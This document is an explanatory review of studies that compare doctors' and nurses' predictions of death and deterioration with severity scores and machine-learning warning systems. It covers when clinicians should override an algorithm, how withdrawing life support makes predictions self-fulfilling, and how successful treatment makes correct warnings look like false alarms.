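| Only one person at a time | 61 | 11 (18%) |
| More than one, never everyone | 51 | 17 (33%) |
| Everyone | 94 | 79 (84%) |

Of the 112 patients who had a prediction of death but no day on which all staff predicted it, 28 (25%) died, hardly more than the 23% for the whole unit. A disputed prediction of death there meant that the patient was at about average risk. However, 25% slightly understates the risk for patients whose staff disagree today, because some of them will later have a day when all staff predict death and so end up in the 84% group.

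Unanimity is also of limited use in deciding when to override a score. In 72 of the 79 deaths that followed a unanimous day, the staff had all predicted death on every day of the stay. Many of these patients were probably so ill that a severity score would also have given a high risk, so there would have been nothing to override. Cox and colleagues saw this overlap in Groningen, where the 41 patients whom the student, nurse and doctor all expected to be dead in six months had higher SAPS II scores than the others. Unanimity was uncommon in the harder cases. In Chicago, staff disagreed at some point about 75% of the patients who stayed at least four days.

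Stricter criteria also missed more deaths. At least one staff member had predicted death for 107 of the 127 patients who died, but only 79 had a day on which staff unanimously predicted it. The AUC was therefore much the same whichever criterion Meadow and colleagues used. When staff disagreed, attendings tended to predict survival and nurses tended to predict death. William Meadow told PulmCCM that the two groups were about equally accurate, so always siding with one of them would not have settled these disputes.

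Other studies also suggest that a prediction is much less informative when a colleague disagrees. In *Short-term mortality in older medical emergency patients can be predicted*, doctors and nurses rated how ill emergency patients were. The likelihood ratio for death within 30 days was 5.1 when both gave a high rating, 1.7 when only the doctor did and 1.1 when only the nurse did. It reached 47 when both chose the most extreme rating, but they did so for only seven patients.

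*Concordance of Nurses and Physicians* found a similar order among 1,086 critical care patients whose doctors and nurses judged each day whether treatment was futile. When both a doctor and a nurse judged it futile, 76% of patients died in the hospital, compared with 57% when only a doctor did and 32% when only a nurse did. However, judging treatment futile is not quite the same as making a prediction, and a doctor who makes that judgment can also stop the treatment.

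Doctors and nurses sometimes agree just because a case is easy. *Nurses and Physicians in a Medical Admission Unit Can Accurately Predict Mortality* counted a doctor and nurse on an acute admissions ward as agreeing if their estimates of a patient's risk of death were within five percentage points. Two people who both think a patient is in little danger will almost always be that close. The AUC was 0.90 when the doctor and nurse agreed and 0.73 when they did not, though the confidence intervals overlapped.

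### Using confidence to decide on overrides

None of these studies recorded what happened when a confident doctor disagreed with an algorithm. If doctors override the algorithm whenever they are confident, the net gain in correct predictions is the algorithm's errors on those patients minus the doctors' errors. In Philadelphia, confident doctors made nine errors in predicting six-month death for 120 patients. The policy would have helped if the algorithm made ten or more errors on the same patients, so that it was right less than 92.5% of the time.

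Most severity scores would probably fall short of that. Predicting survival for everyone would have produced 40 errors. But patients whose outcomes are easy for doctors to predict may also be easy for a good model. A hospital therefore has to measure its algorithm's accuracy on the patients its doctors feel sure about, not on the whole unit.

For hospital death, the doctors made 19 errors in their 158 confident predictions, as many as they would have made by always predicting survival. Eight of these errors were wrong predictions of death. If those count four times as much as wrong predictions of survival, the doctors did considerably worse than that rule. The Philadelphia results therefore do not support letting confident doctors replace a score's prediction of hospital death.

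A confidence rating of 4 or 5 also doesn't correspond to a fixed probability. One doctor may be "very confident" at 80% and another only at 99%. The study did not measure calibration, and the researchers suggest asking for percentages instead. The group's confident predictions of six-month death were correct 94% of the time, but the 47 doctors saw only about 300 patients, so each made an average of six predictions and felt confident about two or three. That is too few to identify a doctor who is often confident but wrong.

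Treatment decisions may also have made some predictions come true, but the researchers thought this effect was small because doctors had predicted only 29 of the 69 hospital deaths.

A confidence rule would also let younger doctors override more often than older ones, and would allow more overrides for less severely ill patients. *Factors associated with physicians' predictions of six-month mortality in critically ill patients* found that older doctors were less confident, and that doctors were less confident about patients with higher APACHE III scores. If doctors learned that a rating of 4 let them replace the algorithm's prediction, some would probably give more 4s, and the ratio of 33 would no longer apply.

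A hospital could still use confidence for six-month predictions while it collects better data. It should record independent percentages from the doctor and the nurse. If the two disagree, they should compare what they know, but the 19 correct predictions out of 20 are a good argument against giving the nurse a veto. If the doctor is unsure, the hospital should adjust the score's prediction rather than replace it. With a likelihood ratio of about 3, an unsure doctor's prediction of death raises a 40% risk to 67% at most, and to less if the doctor is relying on facts already in the score.

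## When a prediction of death leads to the withdrawal of life support

The Philadelphia likelihood ratios are calculated as if doctors had no effect on the outcomes they predict. But a doctor who predicts a death can help cause it by withdrawing life support, and nobody then finds out whether the patient would have survived with further treatment. Such self-fulfilling predictions are probably the most serious reason to doubt the early comparisons in which doctors outperformed severity scores.

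### The Level of Care study

The main evidence on the problem in general intensive care comes from the Level of Care study, which Deborah Cook, Graeme Rocker and their colleagues ran in 15 centers. They followed 851 adults on ventilators who were expected to stay in the ICU for at least 72 hours. Every day, the ICU doctor and the bedside nurse each estimated each patient's chance of surviving the ICU stay.

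*Clinician predictions of intensive care unit mortality* reports that 304 patients died in the ICU, and that doctors gave 341 patients a chance of survival below 10% at least once. Even if all 304 deaths were in that group, 37 of the 341 (11%) survived. The doctors were therefore at least slightly too pessimistic about these patients, even though withdrawing life support may have made some of their predictions come true.

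The researchers then adjusted for how ill the patients were and reported hazard ratios, which compare the rate of death between otherwise similar patients. A 5-point rise in a daily organ dysfunction score multiplied the rate by 2.5, and a patient's preference to limit life support multiplied it by 10. After these adjustments, a doctor's estimate below 10% still predicted death, but a nurse's did not. The doctor's estimate was a stronger predictor than the severity of illness or organ dysfunction.

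Doctors' estimates of survival also predicted whether they would withdraw ventilation. Relias Media's *Why Physicians Withdraw Ventilatory Support in the ICU*, a commentary on the study's 2003 paper, says that doctors withdrew ventilation from 166 patients in anticipation of death, and that six of those patients survived. The rate of withdrawal was 3.5 times as high when doctors put the chance of survival below 10% (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 8.79). The need for drugs to support circulation was the only measure of severity that significantly predicted withdrawal.

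These results could mean that the predictions were self-fulfilling, or that doctors knew something the severity measures left out. Such knowledge could lead a doctor both to give a low estimate of survival and to justifiably withdraw life support. The link between low estimates and death was strongest in patients with less organ dysfunction. A doctor's pessimism differs most from a score's prediction in these patients, so the study is least conclusive where an override would matter most.

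The difference between doctors and nurses suggests that doctors' predictions influenced outcomes, since doctors usually propose withdrawal and nurses usually do not. But the analysis included both estimates, so a nurse's estimate would have added little if it matched the doctor's. Nurses may also have been less accurate.

### How a doctor with no skill can look skilled

Suppose 50 of 100 patients would survive with full treatment. A doctor with no skill picks 40 patients at random and predicts that they will die. With full treatment, 20 of the 40 would die and 20 would live. The doctor then withdraws support from 30 of the 40, again at random, including 15 who would have lived.

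| | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor predicted death** | 35 | 5 |
| **Doctor predicted survival** | 30 | 30 |

The doctor predicted death for 54% of the patients who died (35 of 65) and 14% of those who survived (5 of 35). That gives a likelihood ratio of 3.8 and an AUC of 0.70, all of it due to the withdrawals:

| Patients withdrawn, out of 40 | Deaths caused | AUC | Likelihood ratio |
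|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.63 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 15 | 0.70 | 3.8 |

The same withdrawals make a good score look worse. Suppose a score predicts death for 40 of the 50 patients who would die with full treatment and for 10 of the 50 who would live, which gives an AUC of 0.80. The score correctly predicted that 12 of the 15 patients who die because of withdrawal would survive with full treatment, but these predictions are counted as errors. Its measured AUC falls to 0.73, and its likelihood ratio falls from 4.0 to 3.3, below the unskilled doctor's.

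The effect on overrides is larger still. The doctor predicts death for 20 of the 50 patients the score predicts will live. With full treatment, 16 of those 20 would survive, so the doctor is right about only four. After the withdrawals, 12 of the 16 die along with the other four, so the doctor appears in the hospital's records to have been right in 16 of 20 overrides, or 80%.

This effect does not inflate the accuracy of overrides toward survival. Of the 50 patients predicted to die, the doctor expects 30 to live and continues their treatment. Six survive, so the records show the doctor's true accuracy of 20%. A hospital that reviews its past overrides may therefore greatly overestimate its doctors' accuracy when they changed "will survive" to "will die", but judge it fairly when they did the opposite.

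The example exaggerates what probably happened in the early comparisons. It has doctors withdrawing support from 30% of all patients, but in the Level of Care study 20% had ventilation withdrawn, and most of them were probably much sicker than a random selection of patients. Withdrawal also seems to have become more common over time. Relias Media mentions a survey published in 1994 in which 15% of doctors said they never withdrew ventilation.

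### Brain hemorrhage

Early withdrawal of life support is common after an intracerebral hemorrhage (ICH), which is bleeding into the brain. Doctors often assess these patients with the ICH score, which runs from 0 to 6. Patients get points for reduced consciousness, a large volume of blood, bleeding into the brain's fluid-filled spaces, bleeding in the lower part of the brain, and an age of 80 or over. Among the patients whose data were used to develop the score, 72% of those with 3 points and 97% of those with 4 points died within 30 days.

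Massad, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Association of the ICH Score With Withdrawal of Life‐Sustaining Treatment*, studied 12,426 patients in Florida's stroke registry:

| ICH score | Life support withdrawn | Withdrawn within 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 12.7% | 2.4% |
| 3–4 | 58.3% | 24.2% |
| 5–6 | 72.8% | 50.8% |

Of the 2,129 patients in this registry who died in the hospital, 73% died after a documented withdrawal of life support. The ICH score was the best predictor of withdrawal, but age, region, insurance and race also helped to predict it. Patients with high scores are very ill, so this association doesn't prove that the score caused the decisions to withdraw.

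It is much harder to establish whether those patients would otherwise have lived. Sembill, Gerner and colleagues (2017), in *Severity assessment in maximally treated ICH patients*, examined 583 patients with bleeding in the brain at a German hospital. Doctors limited care within 24 hours for 112 of them, and all 112 died. The researchers matched 69 of these patients with similar patients who received full treatment. Of the 69 fully treated patients, 35 survived and 13 recovered well enough to walk without another person's help. However, the researchers could match patients only on recorded characteristics, and doctors may have seen other signs that the patients whose care they limited were sicker.

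The ICH score predicted early limits on care (AUC 0.88) better than it predicted death (0.80). Among the 471 patients without early limits, its AUC for death was only 0.67. Part of that drop occurred because removing the sickest patients leaves a group that is harder to rank. But the score also overestimated the risk of death for the 45 fully treated patients who scored 4 or more. It predicted that 97% of them would die within three months, and 42% did. A reviewer who changed all 45 predictions to "will survive" would have been right 58% of the time.

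*Full medical support for intracerebral hemorrhage* (Morgenstern, Zahuranec and colleagues, 2015) avoided the matching problem by following 109 patients whose doctors planned full treatment for at least five days. The ICH score predicted that 50% would die within 30 days, but 20% did. By 90 days, 27% had died, 21% were bedridden and needed constant care, and 30% could at least walk unassisted. The study excluded 148 patients with early do-not-resuscitate orders, who were older and less conscious, so the patients it followed had a better outlook from the start. Care had also improved since researchers developed the score more than ten years earlier. The gap of 30 percentage points is therefore an upper estimate of how much early limits on care had raised the predicted death rate.

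Some patients who would survive with treatment would be left severely disabled. Weimer, Nowacki and Frontera (2016), in *Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Therapy in Patients With Intracranial Hemorrhage*, built prediction models from data on fully treated patients and applied them to 26 patients who had died after withdrawal. With continued treatment, the median predicted risk of dying in the hospital was 35%, but the median risk of death or severe disability at one year was 98%. By these estimates, many predictions of hospital death came true only because treatment was withdrawn, but a prediction of death or severe disability at one year would have been right for nearly all the patients even if treatment had continued.

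That conclusion depends on predicting disability well, and disability can improve a great deal. The review *Acute care of spontaneous intracerebral hemorrhage* (2025) cites an analysis of two large trials. Among patients with severe hemorrhages who were severely disabled after a month, more than 40% had a good outcome after a year.

### Cardiac arrest

Doctors face the same problem with patients who remain in a coma after their hearts have been restarted. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, asked 38 experts to review 1,431 such patients at a Pittsburgh hospital. All had died, some after life support was withdrawn and others from organ failure or another arrest. Three or four experts reviewed most cases together, then separately estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left the hospital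 alive if life support had continued.

| Chance of recovery | At least one expert thought it was this high | All experts thought so |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 63.8% of patients | 15.9% |
| 5% or more | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| 10% or more | 14.2% | 1.3% |

The experts' median estimate of the chance of recovery was below 1%, and they agreed on a chance of 10% or more for only 18 patients, so the figure of 63.8% does not mean that most of these patients would have recovered. But the experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic, and nobody can check their estimates. They did recognize good prospects in 30 survivors whose outcomes the researchers had hidden from them.

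Two studies from 2026 suggest that some patients would recover if doctors waited longer before withdrawing life support. *Distinct Trajectories of Consciousness Recovery During Targeted Temperature Management* found that 12.9% of its patients woke late and had a good long-term prognosis, but that during the first 48 hours doctors could not have told them apart from patients who never woke. In *Differentiating Late Awakeners from Non-Awakeners in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors*, 74.3% of those who woke after 72 hours had good neurologic function at six months. In Pittsburgh, a quarter of the withdrawals for poor neurologic prognosis happened within 37 hours of the arrest. A doctor who overrode a prediction of survival at that stage would have had no reliable sign that the patient would never wake.

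### Algorithms trained on these deaths

Hospital records usually don't distinguish deaths after withdrawal of life support from other deaths, so an algorithm trained on them treats both the same way. If doctors tend to withdraw support from patients with a certain scan result, the algorithm will assign those patients a high risk, even if the result has no other effect on survival. A doctor who believes that the result predicts death will share the algorithm's error.

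van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that using a prediction model can harm patients without reducing its AUC. In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to patients with advanced cancer, then decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longer. Patients with fast-growing tumors have shorter expected survival, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients it would have helped. With invented numbers:

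| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumors treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, of 100 with slow-growing tumors | 60 | 60 |
| Alive at six months, of 100 with fast-growing tumors | 40 | 20 |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The new policy causes 20 deaths, and the model's discrimination improves because the gap between the two groups has widened. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result. If a hospital has been treating everyone, treatment harms neither group, and the hospital then reserves it for the group with the better prediction, the AUC cannot fall, however accurate the model was originally. Their proof covers only two groups and a fixed treatment rule, which is much simpler than an ICU, but withdrawing support from patients with a poor prognosis follows the same basic pattern.

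Calibration is a better warning sign. The model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, but only 20% survived. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay well calibrated after its introduction only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where treatment has no effect. However, a hospital might respond to the mismatch by refitting the model, as Le Gall and colleagues did with SAPS II in France. The refitted model would predict 20% and look perfectly calibrated, but it would no longer show that 40% of these patients would survive if treated.

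Developers can instead train a model only on patients who received full treatment, as Sembill and colleagues did for their max-ICH score. Among fully treated patients, it predicted who would be dead or seriously disabled after a year with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.72 for the ICH score. It also put only four of the 583 patients in a category with 100% predicted mortality, while the ICH score put 21 there. The researchers tested the new score on the same patients they had used to build it, which probably makes it look more accurate than it is. The score is also based on few of the very sickest patients, because few of them received full treatment.

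### How much of doctors' accuracy is influence?

The Philadelphia researchers' reply was that doctors had predicted only 29 of the 69 hospital deaths. Pessimistic predictions can't explain the other 40.

That is a good argument about the number of deaths but a weaker one about the likelihood ratio, which depends heavily on the 29 patients. The published figures imply that doctors also predicted death for 20 patients who survived, which gives the ratio of 4.81. If 10 of the 29 would have lived with continued treatment, the true ratio would be about 2.6. In that case, self-fulfilling predictions would have caused only one death in seven but nearly doubled the doctors' apparent likelihood ratio.

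The researchers also suggested that this problem affects six-month outcomes less, because many patients who die after withdrawal would have died within six months anyway. This probably explains some of the difference between the two outcomes, but the ratio of 33 for confident predictions could still be too high. If five of the 33 patients whose deaths doctors had confidently predicted would have been alive with continued treatment, the ratio would fall to about 10. For a patient with a 40% risk, a confident prediction of death would then raise the risk to 87% instead of 96%.

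Studies with longer follow-up can include more deaths caused by withdrawal. In Florida, more than half of the patients with a documented withdrawal or change to comfort care left the hospital alive, many probably for a hospice. They would count as survivors in a study of hospital deaths, but most would count as deaths in a study that followed patients for six months.

The Philadelphia results on disability are harder to attribute to withdrawal. Confident doctors were good at predicting which survivors would be unable to use the toilet alone, and withdrawing life support could not have caused a survivor's disability. Doctors also predicted hospital death no better than nurses, although doctors' greater control over treatment should have helped them most on that outcome. The evidence therefore suggests that doctors have real skill at prediction, but that studies of hospital death overstate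 their skill by an unknown amount.

### Designs that separate skill from influence

The simplest design is to delay withdrawal. Researchers can then record predictions on the first day and see how patients progress while treatment continues. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Intracerebral Hemorrhage* recommends waiting at least 48 to 72 hours before judging most patients' neurologic prognosis. *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest* (2026) studies early predictions within a trial under whose protocol doctors should not withdraw support on neurologic grounds alone before 72 hours. Withdrawals after that point can still affect the six-month results, and 72 hours is too short for some patients who wake late.

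Doctors occasionally postpone withdrawal to allow for organ donation. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments in patients* (2026), a review of decisions after severe brain injury, mentions patients who survived and recovered well after such a delay. These cases show that some confident predictions of death are wrong, but not how many.

Blinding is another option. In the trial described in *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* (2025), an outside doctor who does not know which treatment the patient received makes the prognosis and gives no recommendation on withdrawal. This prevents opinions about the trial's treatment from affecting the prognosis. A test of prognostic skill would also have to hide the prediction from the team treating the patient. Hospitals can easily do that when the prediction comes from an algorithm or an outside doctor, but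 not when it comes from the attending, who is part of that team.

Researchers can also study places or patients where withdrawal is rare. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues did this at several centers in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (2026). But doctors who do not withdraw treatment may still not start it. *Eleven-year retrospective study characterizing patients with severe brain damage* found that withholding treatment was the usual policy for such patients at two Japanese hospitals.

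Excluding every patient whose support was withdrawn correctly reduces the unskilled doctor's AUC to 0.50 in the earlier example, but it creates a different bias by understating a skilled doctor's accuracy. Suppose a skilled doctor predicts death for 40 patients, 36 of whom would die even with full treatment, and withdraws support from the 30 least likely to survive. The doctor's true AUC is 0.82, but the measured AUC is only 0.61 without those 30 patients, because excluding them removes the doctor's surest correct predictions.

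It would also help to ask doctors for a patient's chance of survival if full treatment continues, which is the figure a family needs when deciding whether to continue it. Otherwise, a doctor who says that a patient has a 10% chance of survival may be allowing for a plan to stop treatment next week. *ICU physicians' and internists' survival predictions for patients evaluated for admission* took a similar approach, asking for separate estimates with intensive care and with care on a ward. ICU doctors put the chance of survival above 60% for 59% of patients with intensive care, but for only 25% of patients with ward care.

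A hospital with only ordinary records can calculate the range of possible results by counting every patient who died after withdrawal first as a death and then as a survivor. For the unskilled doctor, the AUC would be 0.70 by the first method and 0.30 by the second, so the records would provide no evidence of skill. The range will often be too wide to be conclusive. When Elmer and colleagues applied the method to their patients, the share with a good outcome could have been anywhere from 26% to 86%. Expert review can narrow the range, but this relies on more human predictions. Still, if overrides toward death improve accuracy only when every death after withdrawal counts as a correct prediction, the hospital has no good reason to allow them.

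## Toronto and Leuven: bedside staff compared with machine-learning warnings

Most of the predictions discussed so far were about death. Many newer machine-learning tools instead warn that a patient may soon get worse, while staff still have time to prevent it. Two studies compared such tools with the doctors and nurses caring for the same patients, one on a general ward in Toronto and the other in five ICUs in Leuven, Belgium.

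### Who caught what in Toronto

In *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness*, Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2023) studied general medical patients at St. Michael's Hospital. They trained a neural network on 22,361 earlier hospital stays to predict which patients would die in the hospital or need intensive care. It used age, sex, housing status, any earlier ICU stay, blood tests and vital signs, grouped into six-hour blocks. The model could not use diagnoses because the hospital coded them only after discharge.

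From April 30 to August 28, 2019, a research assistant visited the ward every weekday and asked attendings, senior residents and nurses which of their patients were likely to die or need intensive care during the stay. The staff made 3,374 predictions about 960 stays without seeing the model's. In 61 of the stays, the patient died or went to the ICU.

For each stay, the researchers drew one clinician's prediction at random and checked whether the model had raised an alarm in the previous 48 hours. They repeated the draw 500 times. The typical result was:

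| Who predicted deterioration | Patients | Died or went to the ICU |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician and model | 11 | 60.0% (about 7) |
| Model only | 23 | 34.8% (8) |
| Clinician only | 54 | 26.5% (14) |
| Neither | 872 | 3.7% (32) |

The clinician and the model disagreed about 22 of the 61 events (36%). The clinicians caught 21 events (34%) and the model caught 15 (24%). At least one of them caught 29 (47%), close to the published median of 49%. The published gains in sensitivity (the share of events caught) of 16% over clinicians and 24% over the model are therefore percentage points. A gain of 16 points over clinicians means that adding the model's warnings increased the share of events caught by almost half. The combined warnings had a positive predictive value of 33%, meaning that one in three was right.

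Neither the clinician nor the model expected the other 32 events, so more than half of all events were shared errors.

The model's AUC was 0.77 and the clinicians' was 0.64, but this comparison favors the model because the clinicians gave yes/no answers. The AUC of a yes/no answer is the average of the share of events caught and the share of uneventful stays correctly identified, which were 34% and 95% for the clinicians. If the model's alarms are also treated as yes/no answers, its AUC falls to about 0.61. But the 48-hour window doesn't capture an advantage of continuous monitoring. Over whole stays, the model flagged 60% of events at some point, and 34% of its alarms were correct.

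Doctors seem to have predicted better than nurses. On the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, residents scored 0.38, attendings 0.37 and nurses 0.27, compared with 0.32 for the model. Verma and colleagues warn that they did not design the study to compare these groups. The model predicted ICU transfers better than every group, but doctors predicted deaths better than the model.

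### Warnings that nobody can cancel

Counting a warning from either the clinician or the model amounts to a one-way override rule. The human may add a warning that the model missed, but may not cancel one that the model raised. Under the reverse rule, the human may cancel warnings but not add them, so a warning stands only if both agree. The Toronto counts show how each rule would have worked. The last two columns add up the errors, first counting a missed event the same as a false alarm and then counting it as four false alarms:

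| Rule | Events caught, of 61 | False alarms | Errors, miss = 1 | Errors, miss = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 15 | 19 | 65 | 203 |
| Clinician alone | 21 | 44 | 84 | 204 |
| Human may only add | 29 | 59 | 91 | 187 |
| Human may only cancel | 7 | 4 | 58 | 220 |

If both kinds of error count equally, letting clinicians add warnings is the worst of the four rules. Overrides then reduce total errors only if more than half of them are right, and the clinicians' additions were right for only 14 of 54 patients. Cancellations would have been right for 15 of 23, so the best rule by this measure is to let clinicians cancel warnings but not add them.

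The ranking reverses when a missed event is four times as bad as a false alarm. Keeping the model's warnings when the clinician disagrees adds 15 false alarms and catches 8 more events, which is worthwhile if a miss is at least about 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm. Adding the clinicians' own warnings brings 40 more false alarms and catches another 14 events, which is worthwhile if a miss is at least about 2.9 times as bad. Between those two thresholds, the hospital should use the model's warnings unchanged. The thresholds are rough because they depend on so few events.

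The ward's staff had told the researchers that they would accept at most two false alarms for every correct one. The combined warnings met that standard only because warnings were more often correct for patients flagged by both clinician and model. Warnings raised only by clinicians included nearly three false alarms for every correct one. A hospital that checks only the overall ratio could miss this.

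The rule also depends on staff continuing to raise warnings. Nadaf, Bench and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Points of Risk in Registered Nurses' Use*, interviewed 16 British nurses about the National Early Warning Score, a simple points system based largely on vital signs. Junior nurses relied on the score too much, and senior nurses sometimes managed deteriorating patients themselves. Either habit can stop a nurse's warning from reaching anyone else. One interviewee in an Austrian study, *Overcoming Barriers in the Introduction of Early Warning Scores*, suggested encouraging staff to call for help whenever they have a worrying gut feeling.

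### The Toronto system in use

St. Michael's began using a warning system called CHARTwatch in the fall of 2020. Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues (2022), in *From compute to care*, explain that it uses a simpler statistical model instead of the neural network because the simpler model performed about as well and needed less computing. Every hour, CHARTwatch sorts patients into low, medium and high risk. When it rates a patient high risk, it pages the patient's doctors and the charge nurse, who then follow a set plan that includes checking vital signs every four hours.

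No doctor has to approve the page, and staff can still call the critical care team without one. On the ward, the system therefore works much like the rule that lets humans add warnings but not remove them. Amol Verma, who led the project, said on CMAJ Podcasts' *AI versus physicians* that ward teams were willing to check three patients to find one who would deteriorate, but that the ICU team lacked the staff to do so. So the system does not alert the ICU automatically, and the ward's clinicians decide when to call.

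*From compute to care* reports that CHARTwatch sent an average of 2.6 alerts a day for about 84 patients. About 26% of alerted stays included a death or an ICU transfer, so there were nearly three false alarms for every correct one.

Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) compared patients admitted before and after the launch of CHARTwatch. Deaths among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, an adjusted relative risk of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.00). Three specialist units without the system also had slightly fewer deaths. After allowing for that, the relative risk was 0.79 (0.50 to 1.24), so the result is consistent with CHARTwatch having no effect.

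The SGEM (2024), a podcast that appraises emergency medicine research, calculated that the main result would lose statistical significance if just seven patients had had a different outcome. It also noted that four of the researchers had co-invented the system and might later receive shares in the company that acquired it. The choice of outcome, deaths outside palliative care, raises another doubt. CHARTwatch sends the palliative care team a daily list of newly high-risk patients. If this led more dying patients to receive palliative care, the measured deaths would fall even if nobody lived longer.

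RWJBarnabas Health, an American hospital group, went further and set up an AI alert to call the rapid response team automatically. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, reports that the team was called more often and fewer inpatients died. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, puts the reduction in mortality at 18%.

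The best evidence that warnings can save lives comes from a randomized trial of a system that learns from nurses' documentation. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the trial covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, and that 0.55% of patients died in units with the system, compared with 0.95% in the others. Nurses' records may capture some of the bedside knowledge that vital signs and blood tests leave out, in which case the algorithm can use a nurse's concern even when the nurse does not raise an alarm.

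### Kidney injury in Leuven

Flechet, Falini and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning versus physicians' prediction of acute kidney injury*, tested the AKIpredictor, an online set of machine-learning models. Acute kidney injury is an abrupt loss of kidney function, which doctors recognize from rising creatinine in the blood or falling urine output. The study followed 252 patients, 30 of whom (12%) developed a moderate or severe injury within a week. Doctors gave a percentage risk and a yes/no prediction up to three times, without seeing the models' results.

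The first model uses little more than blood sugar, suspected sepsis and whether the patient needs circulatory support. Later models add blood tests, the APACHE II score, blood pressure and urine output.

The researchers used net benefit to judge whether the percentages were good enough to act on. Net benefit depends on the threshold, which is the risk above which treatment is worthwhile. For example, if missing an injury is nine times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, the threshold is 10%. A prediction is useful at a given threshold if it leads to better decisions than either treating everyone or treating nobody.

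| Time of prediction | Patients | AUC, doctors | AUC, model | Useful thresholds, doctors | Useful thresholds, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On admission | 120 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0–26% | 0–74% |
| First morning | 187 | 0.94 | 0.89 | mainly 0–10% | 0–48% |
| After 24 hours | 89 | 0.95 | 0.89 | mainly 0–67% | mainly 0–50% |

The doctors ranked patients by risk slightly better than the model at each time point, but the difference was never significant. They had newer information because they made their predictions later, on average by 68 minutes on admission and 140 minutes on the first morning. The model's percentages were better calibrated, most clearly at the first two time points, because the doctors overestimated the risk.

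The published figures for the first morning imply that doctors predicted kidney injury for 35 patients, 11 of whom developed it. Of the 152 patients for whom they predicted no kidney injury, two developed it. When doctors tend to overestimate risk, many of their alarms are false, but their reassurance is worth taking seriously.

The best override rule for these doctors depends on what they do after a warning. The usual precautions, keeping the circulation stable and avoiding drugs that harm the kidneys, do little harm to a patient who doesn't need them, so it makes sense to let either the doctor or the model raise the alarm. Flechet and colleagues point out that a toxic or expensive treatment would require a much higher threshold. Giving such a drug to all 35 patients would expose 24 of them to it unnecessarily. In that situation, it is better to let the doctor cancel the model's warning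 but not add one. The same reasoning applies to a prediction of death that might lead doctors to withdraw life support, because a false alarm could then cause an avoidable death.

Senior doctors had higher AUCs than juniors at all three time points, by 0.04 to 0.06. Doctors who felt highly confident had higher AUCs than the rest on admission (0.85 against 0.74) and after 24 hours (0.98 against 0.89), but not on the first morning. The researchers suggest that doctors who are unsure might consult the model.

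Blending the doctors' and the model's predictions gave better calibration than the doctors' predictions alone but did not rank patients significantly better. This is compatible with SUPPORT, where blending raised the AUC by 0.04, because the Leuven study could easily have missed a gain of that size with about 13 injuries among the patients compared on the first morning.

### When treatment makes a warning look wrong

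Withdrawing life support can make a wrong prediction of death come true. Successful treatment makes a correct warning look like a false alarm in the hospital's records, because it prevents the predicted event.

Suppose that 80 of 1,000 patients on a ward will deteriorate unless they get extra care. A system warns staff about 100 patients, including 40 of the 80. Its measured accuracy depends on how many of those 40 the staff save:

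| Warned patients saved, of 40 | Warnings that look right | Events that look caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% | 0.72 |
| 20 | 20% | 33% | 0.62 |
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 0.45 |

The warnings are equally good in every row. If staff save every patient they can, the system appears to do worse than guessing, because the only patients who deteriorate are those it missed.

This can also distort a hospital's view of overrides. For example, a doctor might disagree with all 100 warnings on a ward that responds to them anyway and saves 20 patients. If the doctor was right about 60, the records will show 80, because the 20 saved patients did not deteriorate either. If the hospital then lets the doctor cancel warnings, patients like those 20 will deteriorate. Warnings that a doctor adds have the opposite problem, because they look less accurate the better the staff respond to them.

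In the 2019 Toronto comparison, the ward had no warning system, so nobody acted on the model's predictions and they couldn't affect patients' outcomes. But clinicians could act on their own worries, and some of their 44 apparent false alarms may have been about patients they saved. Clinicians could also influence ICU transfers, but this probably inflated their accuracy only slightly, since about four of the 54 patients whom they alone flagged went to the ICU.

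Predictions of dialysis have a similar weakness, because a doctor who expects a patient to need dialysis can also order it. *Accuracy of clinicians' ability to predict the need for renal replacement therapy* found that doctors' estimates were strongly linked to which patients received dialysis, even after allowing for creatinine, urine output and the SOFA score.

In Leuven, doctors may sometimes have seemed to overestimate risk because they prevented the injuries they predicted. If a doctor put a patient's risk at 40% and then prevented the injury by stopping a harmful drug, the estimate would look too high. Flechet and colleagues suggest that just asking doctors about the kidneys may have prevented some injuries.

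CHARTwatch suggests how large the effect could be. Among patients who triggered an alert after the launch, 7.1% died without palliative care, compared with 10.3% of earlier patients who would have triggered one. If the alerts caused the whole difference, they prevented nearly a third of these deaths and made the system look that much worse at predicting them. However, the confidence interval for this result includes no effect.

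Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that a nurse on another ward that uses the system could remember only one ICU transfer since it was introduced. That could mean that the alerts work very well or that most of them are false, and counting transfers among alerted patients cannot show which.

Retraining the model on such records could undo the benefit. The new model would learn that patients with these warning signs usually do well, so it would lower their predicted risk and stop alerting staff to them. *From compute to care* describes this as an unsolved problem. The researchers are exploring training labels that would still mark a patient as high risk when treatment prevented the event.

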